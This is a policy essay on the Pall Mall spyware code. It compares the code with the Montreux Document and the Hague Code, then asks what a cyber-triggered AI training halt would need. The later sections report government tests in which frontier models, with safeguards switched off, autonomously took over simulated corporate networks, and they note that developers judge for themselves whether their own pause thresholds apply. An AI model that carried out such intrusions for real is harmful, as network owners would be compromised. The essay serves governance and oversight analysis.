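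The number of countries also doesn't show whether spyware use is rising or falling. Apple doesn't publish how many people it warned in each one, and a country with one target counts the same as a country with several hundred. If the next batch of warnings covers 120 countries, operators may have become more active, or Apple may have got better at catching them. A fall would be just as hard to interpret, because John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab warned that people who receive no notification may still have spyware on their phones.

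The notifications are more useful as leads for investigators. Recipients often take their phones to Access Now or Citizen Lab, which can sometimes identify the product and its likely operator. An investigation that tied an infection after April 2025 to an endorsing government would be much stronger evidence about the Code than any count of countries.

### Workshops and a promise to review progress

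Britain and France hold quarterly workshops where officials from governments that have endorsed the Code compare practices and discuss how to strengthen their national rules. According to Panagiotopoulos, the two hosts also intend to monitor progress and measure the effect of the Code's recommendations. This would add to the regular reviews promised in the Code, which have no set dates.

The workshops may be doing some good. An official writing a country's first rules on government hacking can learn a lot from one who has already done it, and may speak more frankly with no journalists in the room. But because the workshops are private, outsiders cannot know which governments attend, what they admit to or whether they change anything afterwards.

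The Process has no secretariat, so follow-up depends on staff in two foreign ministries that also have to keep the other governments' support. Members are not required to report publicly, and they have no procedure for complaining about another member. A Greek official who wanted to object when the Treasury removed Hamou from its list could not have done so through the Code.

Participants at the November 2026 meetings seem to have recognised the problem. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that much of the discussion was about making the follow-up to both texts more concrete, and implementation is next on the agenda.

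### Paulus's tracker, and why governments may refuse it

In June 2025, Paulus had proposed a way to do this. A consortium of academics and civil society groups would record what each endorsing state had done to carry out the Code, along with any violations. Governments and companies that support the Process would jointly fund it. Governments, alone or in groups, would also report on their own progress and share the reports with one another and, ideally, with the consortium.

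Alongside these reports, every endorsing state would fill in the same questionnaire, which governments and outside participants would design together. Paulus's model is a survey that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research developed for the UN's cyber norms. Standard questions would make the answers comparable, unlike most free-form national reports. She also suggests that supporters discuss setting up a secretariat to collect the questionnaires and publish anonymised results. Once there was enough data, later conferences would consider whether to hold governments to account for failing to act.

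Freedom House proposes a simpler version in which civil society groups would meet the relevant authorities every quarter to assess progress, and governments would keep their own trackers. This would be easier to start because it needs no new institution, but each country's groups would have only as much access as their government allowed.

Paulus's design would fix the most basic problem with the evidence, since a questionnaire repeated every year or two would show when changes happened. It would work better if countries such as Norway and Canada also agreed to answer it. Anonymising the results is a weaker part of the plan. They could show that 15 of 27 governments had an independent body to review hacking, but not which 12 lacked one, so nobody could press those 12 to create one. The public record of violations would have to make up for this, and the people compiling it would depend partly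 on money from the governments and companies they were criticising.

Governments have several reasons to refuse. The security argument that Paulus described to Panagiotopoulos applies most to states with poorer militaries and intelligence agencies, for which even a general answer could be revealing. A small country that reports buying from one vendor tells its adversaries which product to defend against, while a large agency with its own engineers gives away much less by answering.

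Unless the consortium can check the answers, a questionnaire would also discourage governments from investigating their own police. A government that investigates and reports three abuses would look worse than one that investigates nothing and reports none.

Regular reporting also raises a legal and political worry. Paulus writes that the Code's voluntary norms can become politically binding over time, as endorsing states come to expect action from one another, and that supporters should consider whether they want this. Ministers who endorsed the text because it bound them to nothing may see regular reporting as the start of that process. The hosts would have to press for reporting from governments whose support they need, while also trying to recruit countries such as Spain that have not endorsed the Code.

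Secrecy does not justify refusing every question, because a government can answer some without naming a target, a vendor or a tool. It can say whether a court reviews its hacking, whether it has a process for reporting software flaws, and how many spyware export licences it refused last year. Britain and France could answer the first two from rules they have already published. If they did, other endorsing states would find it harder to claim that such questions endanger national security.

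## How other voluntary codes gained members and force

Endorsing the Code has changed little that outsiders can see, but nineteen months is early for a voluntary text. The Code was inspired by the Montreux Document of 2008, which covers private military companies. At the same age, the Montreux Document had no industry code, auditors or secretariat, though all three came later. About three-quarters of the world's governments have joined the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, but it has hardly become stricter.

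### Why governments choose soft law

Soft law is quicker to agree than a treaty and easier to revise when the technology changes. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty but can endorse a non-binding text alone. Agencies that would refuse to admit outside inspectors can accept a text that leaves the judgement to them. Governments that disagree about the aim can also support the same wording.

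Breaking soft law also does less harm to the states involved. When a state breaks a treaty, the others may retaliate, which usually hurts both sides. Governments that expect some violations may prefer a text that doesn't require anyone to respond, although it will also deter fewer violations.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three properties of an agreement, and "non-binding" describes only the first. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the states that accept it. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they give a third party, such as a court or secretariat, to interpret and apply it. Each can be high or low independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West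 accord on security and human rights, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise.

The Pall Mall Code is at the bottom of the scale of obligation, which runs from unconditional duties down to texts that expressly deny any intent to be bound. The first sentence of *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* calls the code "voluntary and non-binding".

The Code is mostly imprecise, with a few exceptions such as the practice of licensing exports only to a specific end-user. Vague rules aren't always weak. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly" may slow drivers down more than a 55-mile-an-hour limit if they normally drive at 50. National courts can also make a vague rule more precise by deciding cases. Internationally there is often no such court, and vague rules are left to "the very actors whose conduct they are intended to govern". This is true of the Code's rules,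 because it delegates no authority to anyone else.

The Code scores low on all three, which puts it in the bottom row of Abbott and colleagues' table of legal forms, next to the Group of 7. A non-binding text can still delegate some administrative work. For example, Abbott and colleagues place the High Commissioner on National Minorities of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe among arrangements with low obligation and moderate delegation. Endorsing states could therefore create a Pall Mall secretariat without turning the Code into a treaty.

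Some weak international agreements have been followed by stronger ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational, and a binding covenant later spelled out many of its principles. In 1985 governments agreed a binding but vague convention on the ozone layer, and two years later they added the precise Montreal Protocol. But Abbott and colleagues also mention the whaling regime, whose legal strength stayed about the same, and exchange rates, where governments moved from fixed rules to looser ones. They take no position on whether international rules generally become stricter over time.

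### What good compliance would prove

Suppose a 2027 survey found that all 27 endorsing states were following the Code. Scholars of international law have argued for decades about how impressive such high compliance is.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments rarely violate agreements deliberately. More often, the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the promised changes take time. They admit that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply, because there is no sensible way to count compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait, but it also respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia every day. They instead adopt the tendency as a working assumption, partly because officials have too little time to reassess every rule and so usually follow the existing one. Governments also negotiate agreements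 to suit their interests, and sometimes discover those interests while negotiating.

If they are right, the best remedies are clearer wording, technical help and more openness. The quarterly Pall Mall workshops fit this approach well, because a small licensing office that has never examined spyware needs training more than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance is high mainly because governments choose easy agreements. They compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to simpler music. To judge an agreement, we therefore need to know its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

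Deeper agreements, they argue, need stronger enforcement. Their model has two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and could agree to lower it. Both gain from a joint cut, but each can gain more for a while by cheating. The agreement survives if the punishment costs a cheat at least as much as the cheating earned:

G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Here G is the one-off gain from cheating, L is what the cheating country loses in each period of punishment, n is the number of periods, and d is the weight a country gives to the next period compared with this one. With d at 0.95, a 5 per cent tariff cut needs a punishment of two periods. The deepest cut that can be sustained is about 37 per cent, which requires a permanent return to high tariffs as the punishment. The sum in brackets is about 1.9 for two periods and 19 for a permanent punishment, so for the same L, the permanent punishment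 can offset a one-off gain roughly ten times as large.

The Code has no punishment for breaking a promise, so n is zero and so is the right-hand side. Under the model, governments then keep only the promises they gain nothing by breaking. The model slightly understates their incentive to comply, since a government caught breaking its word may suffer embarrassment or lose some cooperation from its allies.

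The model fits export controls better than domestic surveillance. A country that refuses to license spyware exports while its neighbours continue may lose the company to them, which is the kind of temptation the model describes. When a government hacks its own journalists, other states usually lose nothing directly, so they have little reason to punish it. Any pressure has to come from courts, voters, companies or campaigners.

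A case in Downs and colleagues suggests how enforcement can work without a tribunal. From 1954 to 1978 governments restricted the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required tankers to install separate tanks for ballast water, so that it no longer mixed with oil, and to carry a certificate. Ports could detain or turn away a ship without one. A day's detention cost the operator some $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was easier to check, which supports Chayes and Chayes, but inspectors could also deny a violator access to its market.

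For the Code, I find Downs and colleagues more persuasive. Chayes and Chayes write about treaties, and part of their argument depends on the sense of legal duty that treaties create, which a non-binding text mostly lacks. Their distinction between ambiguity and choice is also hard to apply here, because the governments that drafted the Code chose its vague wording. Lack of capacity may explain slow progress in some endorsing states, but it can't explain much in the United States, France or Italy. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution also fits their argument poorly, because its language was clear, its parties had adequate time, and those with more political capacity did not comply better.

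### Depth or members

If strict rules tempt some governments to cheat, one solution is to leave those governments out so that the remaining members can set and enforce a higher standard. Downs and colleagues suggest that this may be why many demanding agreements have few members and why larger ones tend to require little. They say they do not know whether states have to choose between strict rules and broad membership.

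Governments can avoid the choice in at least two ways. One is to start with a loose text that many will accept and tighten it later, as they did for the ozone layer. Chayes and Chayes defend such texts against the charge that they are worthless compromises, arguing that a loose commitment may lead to more serious attention to a problem. But members who joined for the loose version may resist every attempt to tighten it.

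Governments can also keep the broad text and write stricter rules alongside it for those willing to go further. The smaller group can then adopt those rules without waiting for the other members, who don't have to accept them.

The Code has few members and shallow commitments, so it has not obviously gained from trading membership against strictness. Its supporters could probably recruit more governments without weakening it much, or make it stricter without losing many members.

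### Montreux: from a document to a contract clause

In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected US diplomats, killed 17 civilians in a Baghdad square. Governments had hired many such companies in Iraq and Afghanistan, and many people believed that no law applied to them. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had already begun work on the problem, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *Private military and security companies* (2026). The Montreux Document followed in 2008.

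Its first part restates the international law that already binds states when such companies operate in armed conflict. This was useful because it made it harder for a participating government to claim that no law applied to its contractors. The second part lists good practices, such as licensing companies, setting training requirements and punishing misconduct. The Pall Mall Code resembles this second part.

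The 17 original states included the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)*. The United States was the largest customer, and Iraq and Afghanistan were where the problem was most visible. Pall Mall, by contrast, began with several important customers but without Israel or India.

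A government joins the Montreux Document by sending a short diplomatic note. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces and police, supplies a template. By the end of 2014, 51 states were participating, according to the Swiss government's *Private military and security companies* (2014). The total was 59 around the document's fifteenth anniversary in 2023, according to FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, an interview with two Swiss officials. Thirty-four states had joined in the first six years and only eight in the next nine or so.

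Stricter rules came through the companies, which in 2010 adopted an International Code of Conduct that Switzerland had helped to start. More than 700 companies had signed it by 2013, when signing required very little. That year governments, companies and civil society groups founded an association, ICoCA, to monitor compliance and hear complaints. Ten years later Swiss officials counted 126 companies that had adopted the code. Most of the early signatories evidently did not want the supervision, which is a clear example of the trade-off between strictness and membership.

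To earn the association's certificate, a company must first satisfy an approved outside auditor that it meets a recognised standard, according to ICoCA's *Certification*. ICoCA then makes its own assessment and continues to monitor the company. One of the recognised standards is PSC.1, an American national standard for how security companies manage their operations. UKAS's *CIS 10 Certification of the Management Systems of Private Security Companies*, guidance from Britain's accreditation body, says PSC.1 was written in response to a requirement in the industry code.

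The standard made it much easier for purchasers to act, because an official buying guards for an embassy can't readily judge whether a bidder respects human rights but can ask for a certificate. The US Defense Department wrote PSC.1 into its rules for security contractors abroad. In 2013 the State Department said it expected to require ICoCA membership from bidders for its main contract to protect diplomats. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers Association Launch* quotes a milder government statement, apparently Britain's, which "strongly encourages" companies to obtain certification and join.

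Private customers followed in some places. ICoCA (2022) reported that a growing number of clients in Iraq, where many security companies had joined, required membership from the companies they hired. The association has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the clients' incentives. An oil company whose guards shoot a protester may face a lawsuit, and having hired a certified security company helps it show that it chose the guards carefully. Once enough clients ask for certification, security companies without it lose work. ICoCA's *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that many companies in developing markets such as Iraq now apply directly for certification.

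Switzerland went further and changed its law. Aegis Defence Services, a large British security company, had opened an office there in 2010, and the Swiss discovered that they had no federal rules for it. Since 2015, companies have had to declare security services to the government before providing them abroad from Switzerland. By the time of the FDFA interview, officials had received more than 2,500 declarations and examined each one. Swiss companies working in dangerous environments must also belong to the association, according to ICoCA's *Switzerland* (2024).

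The Montreux Document supplied much of the content of the Swiss law, but the arrival of Aegis gave legislators a reason to pass it. The same is probably true elsewhere. The Swiss officials found that 46 of the 59 participating states had a specific law on these companies, but the figure doesn't show how many of those laws came after the document or because of it.

### Where Montreux failed

ICoCA is still fairly small, with 170 members in mid-2025, up 7 per cent from the start of that year, according to its *Q2 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Far fewer companies were certified, with a recent count of 66. Companies can join at three levels, and many begin at a lower one. Under ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct* (2022), affiliates have no vote and need no certification, but they must still follow the code. Easier entry may bring in companies that later seek full certification, but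 buyers can infer less from membership alone than they used to.

Certification also has limits, because auditors mainly examine how a company manages its operations, and a company with excellent procedures can still employ a guard who shoots somebody. ICoCA tries to address this by using civil society groups as local monitors. In its 2024–25 report, ICoCA (2025) described its first field-based review, at the North Mara gold mine.

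The system's worst failure is that it does not reach companies like Russia's Wagner Group. Russia has not joined the Montreux Document, and Wagner needed no certificate to fight in Ukraine and several African countries, because its clients, the Russian state and governments that wanted fighters, didn't ask for one. Gabriel Lüchinger, a Swiss official, argued that Wagner makes the document more relevant and that smaller local companies provide most security services. He is right about the market, but a system that improves the average company can still miss the ones that do the most harm. The Swiss foreign ministry said in 2026 that control of these companies "remains fragmentary" and that violators often escape proper punishment.

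This weakness would be more serious for spyware. Mining companies, shipping lines and aid agencies hire guards, and many worry about lawsuits. Governments are the main customers for spyware, and an abusive government has no reason to demand a certificate. People also know when a guard has beaten them and can complain to ICoCA, but most people whose phones have been hacked never find out. An auditor of spyware vendors would need to see customer records that governments treat as secret.

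Certification could still affect vendors that want to sell to both careful and careless governments. If the United States, Britain, France and Germany all bought only from certified companies, a vendor would have to decide whether its abusive customers were worth more than those four. Paragon's marketing suggests some companies already see commercial value in a good reputation.

### The Hague Code: many members, modest duties

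Unlike Montreux and Pall Mall, the Hague Code began with a reporting duty. Each subscribing state promises to send the others an annual declaration about its ballistic missiles and related policies, and to notify them before it launches a missile or a space rocket. The launch notices are meant to keep other countries from mistaking a test for an attack. Subscribing states also promise "maximum restraint" in developing missiles, but the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, stresses that they may still possess missiles.

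Joining the Hague Code of Conduct (HCoC) is free and gives a government access to other members' reports. These terms attracted about 100 states in 2002. The German Federal Foreign Office's *List of HCoC Subscribing States* (2016) lists 138 members, and there are now 145. Austria runs the online platform and acts as the secretariat.

The Hague Code's original supporters included the United States, Russia, Britain and France. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria have never joined. The number of members therefore makes the code look more complete than it is, since most of them, including Tuvalu, have no ballistic missiles to declare and can easily keep a promise to announce launches.

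India is the one major holdout that later subscribed to the Hague Code. It did so in June 2016, a few weeks before it entered the Missile Technology Control Regime, a smaller group of states that coordinate their export controls on missile technology. India wanted to join that group, and subscribing to the code helped its case. The Pall Mall hosts have no comparable reward to offer Israel or India, although preferential access to government contracts for those countries' vendors might serve as one.

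China showed the limits of voluntary launch notification in July 2026, when it fired a submarine-launched missile that landed in the Pacific about 300 kilometres from Tonga. It had warned several countries, but the US State Department complained that China's notice came only hours before the launch and contained too little detail. In August the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China's ambassador called the statement political. He said China had given its earlier notices voluntarily and was not bound by that practice or by the Hague Code.

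Even if China had subscribed to the Hague Code, it would have been difficult to accuse it of breaking the 24-hour standard, because the code sets no deadline for launch notices. It also does not firmly define which launches the notices should cover. Giving notice is the subscribing states' main duty, but after almost 24 years they have not settled these two basic terms.

There is little public evidence on how many subscribing states report. Governments file their declarations and notices on a platform built for those states, so outsiders can't count them directly. Even the largest missile powers have failed to report at times. In 2008 Russia suspended its launch notices and complained that the United States was not sending any. An overall reporting rate would also be hard to interpret. If 45 states without missiles failed to report, the rate would fall to 69 per cent without putting anyone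 in more danger, but one missing notice from Russia could matter a great deal.

Membership has not restrained Russia's use of missiles either. At the subscribing states' annual meeting in May 2026, the European Union condemned Russian missile strikes on Ukraine, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026). The meeting also created a "troika" of the past, present and future chairs to improve continuity, which may help diplomats but adds no duty for governments.

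Some of the holdouts give launch notices under narrower agreements, China with Russia and Pakistan with India. Each agreement is between neighbours with nuclear missiles, so both sides have a strong reason to report. China would get much less in return for a general promise to 145 governments.

### From voluntary text to enforceable rule

Both cases suggest that voluntary texts become stricter when somebody ties them to a decision that already has consequences, such as awarding a contract or issuing a licence, and that time alone has very little effect. The table compares five steps that tie a text to such a decision.

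| Step | Montreux Document and ICoCA | Hague Code | Pall Mall Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | American rules for contractors; some private clients | None | Under discussion |
| Export licensing | Advance declarations in Switzerland | Left to separate export control groups | Recommended in the Code; existing controls predate it |
| Domestic law | 46 participating states have a specific law | No general requirement | No new law clearly linked to the Code |
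| Reporting duties | Companies report to ICoCA | Annual declarations and launch notices | None |
| Secretariat | DCAF for states; ICoCA for companies | Austria | None |

The Pall Mall Process has made the most progress on export licensing, where endorsing states have both the Code's tests and Brockmann's guide. Licensing officials already have legal powers, so they could adopt those tests without waiting for parliament. The voluntary Code could then lead them to refuse a company a licence.

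Purchasing conditions are at an earlier stage, and the American order of 2023 came before the Process. The Guidelines could do for spyware what the industry code did for private security, but nobody has yet turned them into a standard an auditor can use. An auditor could use a requirement to keep a written risk assessment for every customer, or to record every suspension of service and the reason for it, but not a requirement to "take human rights into account."

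The lack of a secretariat would be the easiest gap to fill, because one willing government or institute would be enough. Austria provides the secretariat for the Hague Code, and DCAF provides one for the Montreux states. A Pall Mall secretariat could start by publishing which governments had answered the questionnaire Paulus proposed, without judging the answers. But the Hague Code has had both a secretariat and a reporting duty from the start and is still shallow, which suggests that a secretariat would improve the evidence more than it would change behaviour.

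Domestic law will probably come last, and irregularly. Switzerland legislated after a controversial company moved there, and a spyware scandal could prompt legislation elsewhere if officials have a draft ready. The governments behind the Montreux Document needed another five years to get an association that could supervise companies. At that pace, counting from the Code's adoption, spyware vendors would come under a similar association in 2030.

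## What an AI halt triggered by cyber capability would need

Neither the Code nor the Guidelines limits AI development. Paragraph 2.b of *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* warns about AI but contains no requests or requirements for the companies that train the models.

AI was a bigger subject at the November 2026 conference. Martin reports that the French foreign ministry afterwards promised further work, because AI, the automation of some functions and new business models raise new questions for governments and companies.

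Endorsing states would first have to decide whether a frontier model counts as a CCIC. Companies sell these models for general uses such as writing software and answering letters, but some can also break into networks. If states counted such a model as a CCIC, the Code's export practices would apply to selling access to it abroad. Training would fall under a much looser practice, which asks states to ensure that companies develop CCICs responsibly and for lawful purposes. A developer that trains a model to find and fix software flaws could easily meet that standard.

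### The parts of a halt

A cyber-triggered halt has six parts. Governments need a measurable threshold, a body that tests models against it, and a rule for who declares that a model has crossed it. They also have to define which activity must stop, find a way to verify that it has stopped, and agree on the conditions for restarting it.

| Part | Closest thing in the Pall Mall texts | What is missing |
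|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Companies stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk | A number or a standard test |
| Testing body | Courts or other independent bodies review government hacking | A body that measures what a tool can do |
| Declaration | Each government or company judges its own case | A decision that binds anyone else |
| Activity that stops | Sales, support and unlicensed exports | Development |
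| Verification | Checks on vendors and customers; internal records of who authorised a use | Inspections, or reports to other governments |
| Resuming | Nothing in the Code | Conditions and a procedure |

The Code has states encourage agencies and companies to keep a "robust ICT security perimeter" around intrusion tools so that the tools don't leak. This practice would transfer quite directly to AI. A trained AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals a copy of them has the model's abilities, whatever governments have agreed about training. For a halt to work, states would need to require developers to secure their weights, rather than just encourage it.

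### Testing models on simulated networks

Governments have done more work on the threshold than on the other parts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

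A real attack takes many such steps, in the right order, on several machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which models an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

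AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI consulted the NCSC and built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The speed of progress surprised AISI, the AFP news agency reported in Geo News' *OpenAI models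 crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In response, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

### How quickly the skill grows

AISI also estimates a "time horizon" for each model. It takes a set of narrower hacking tasks, works out how long each would take a human expert, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

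In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If the doubling time is D months, then after t months:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/D)

With D at 8 the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and with D at 4.7 about 5.9-fold.

Suppose governments had agreed in autumn 2025 to halt training once a model's horizon reached eight hours. That is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, or nearly five doublings, so on the faster trend the halt would have come about 23 months later, in the late summer of 2027. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5, and under the same token limit it completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Negotiators who relied on the trend would have had less time than the Pall Mall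 governments needed for either the Code or the Guidelines.

AISI does not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its estimate for the earlier period is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit research group, imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. But AISI has only six tasks at the long end, with few human timings for them. Its longest task is 12 hours, and the best models have reached the limit of what the set can measure.

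### What a threshold would have to specify

A rule such as "training stops when a model can take over a corporate network" would leave most of the dispute unresolved. Suppose the agreed threshold were solving The Last Ones in at least half of attempts. The April version of Mythos Preview, with 3 out of 10, would fall below it, and the newer version, with 6 out of 10, would be above it. But ten attempts are too few to distinguish the two reliably. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for the April version and 26 to 88 per cent for the newer one. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 is much clearer, because its interval starts at about 74 per cent. A usable threshold would have to specify the number of attempts and how to handle borderline results.

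The trigger would also have to specify a token budget for its tests. AISI limits its narrower tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and it says this limit understates what they can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. The budget also matters for the halt itself, because an existing model can get better at hacking without further training if its user spends more on each attack.

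Tests also become outdated quickly. In the summer of 2026, solving Zero Energy would have seemed a demanding threshold, but two models had passed it by December. Governments could instead describe a real-world ability in the agreement and let the testers update the tests used to measure it. This approach would last longer but give the testers much more discretion.

AISI's tests leave out some obstacles, which makes the models look more dangerous than they are. The Last Ones had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Zero Energy was a harder target but still had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 points out. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results from the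 released versions. Testing without safeguards is the right choice for a halt, since someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

Token limits and simple supporting software, by contrast, make models look weaker. Tests of attacking skill cannot measure how much the same skill helps defenders. British government pilot projects using frontier models found and helped fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in the government's own systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

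AISI tests models that developers have already trained, so a halt triggered by its results could stop only further training of the same model or work on the next one. To prevent a dangerous model from being built, developers would have to submit unfinished versions for testing during training.

### Who tests and who decides

AISI is the obvious candidate for the testing body. Britain's AI minister told Parliament that it has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He also argued that the government cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products.

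AISI still depends on those companies for access, especially to models without safeguards. Its published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, though it expects to test others. A single institute's testing can also be interrupted. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in August 2026 and could resume most testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A halt that relied on AISI alone would have had no working trigger during those weeks.

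A second institute would help, and AISI has already worked with one. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete exploit for a vulnerability it is given. This shows that two governments can assess a model together even if neither regulates the company that made it.

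Deciding what a result means is harder. If each government judged for itself whether a model had crossed the line, as licensing officials do under the Code, the first to stop would fall behind the rest. A government with a leading AI company would have a strong reason to find fault with the test, and the setup error in Zero Energy would have given it an excuse. Governments could avoid this by agreeing that a published result automatically starts the halt unless a second institute fails to reproduce it within, say, 30 days. This rule would occasionally stop training because of a bad measurement, but that seems a better risk than leaving the decision to the governments with the most to lose from a halt.

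### What developers say they will do

Several developers set their own cyber thresholds before Mythos Preview appeared. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two. A model is "High" if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI must have safeguards for such a model before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could build working zero-days for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

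The "Critical" rule is a halt triggered by cyber capability, but it applies only to OpenAI. OpenAI also decides when the rule takes effect, and the framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Zero Energy shows why the first of these matters. The OpenAI models broke into a fairly secure network without human help, along paths that AISI had not planted. That looks a lot like the second half of the "Critical" definition. OpenAI could reasonably answer that an undefended simulation isn't a well-protected target. Under the framework, OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the result fits the definition.

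The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. If a model reaches that threshold, the framework calls for stronger protection of its weights and a review of the safety case before general release. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal cyber threshold, but listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and tiered access as a possible response.

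### April 2026

Anthropic roughly followed a tiered-access approach with Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and patch flaws before attackers had a similar model.

Several parts of a halt were in place. AISI had a demanding test, ran it and published the result, and the developer voluntarily held back general release. But nobody had agreed in advance on a threshold that would have a consequence for training. Without that threshold, even a more accurate test would not have let anyone declare that Mythos Preview had crossed it, and AISI's results led to advice about installing updates and controlling access.

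A good argument for Project Glasswing is that a halt would not patch software flaws. Defenders needed a capable model to find them, and Anthropic gave them one. But one company's restraint protects defenders only until another company catches up. GPT-5.5 soon matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and by December two OpenAI models had broken into a harder network.

Governments could have pursued both responses. If training of the next model had been halted, defenders could still have used the existing one and would have had more time to apply the patches. The burden would have fallen on the developers and on everyone who would have benefited from the next model's other abilities.

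### The Seoul commitments

Governments and companies had come close to agreeing on a trigger two years earlier. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe AI risks and take this further at the next summit, in Paris. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

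The company text had the right structure because it connected a threshold to a promise to stop development. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether safeguards could reduce the risk enough to continue.

The commitments led about a dozen companies to publish frameworks, but the promise to stop has weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Governments made less progress than the companies. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no shared thresholds, and Britain and the United States did not sign it.

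### Whether to measure training or hacking

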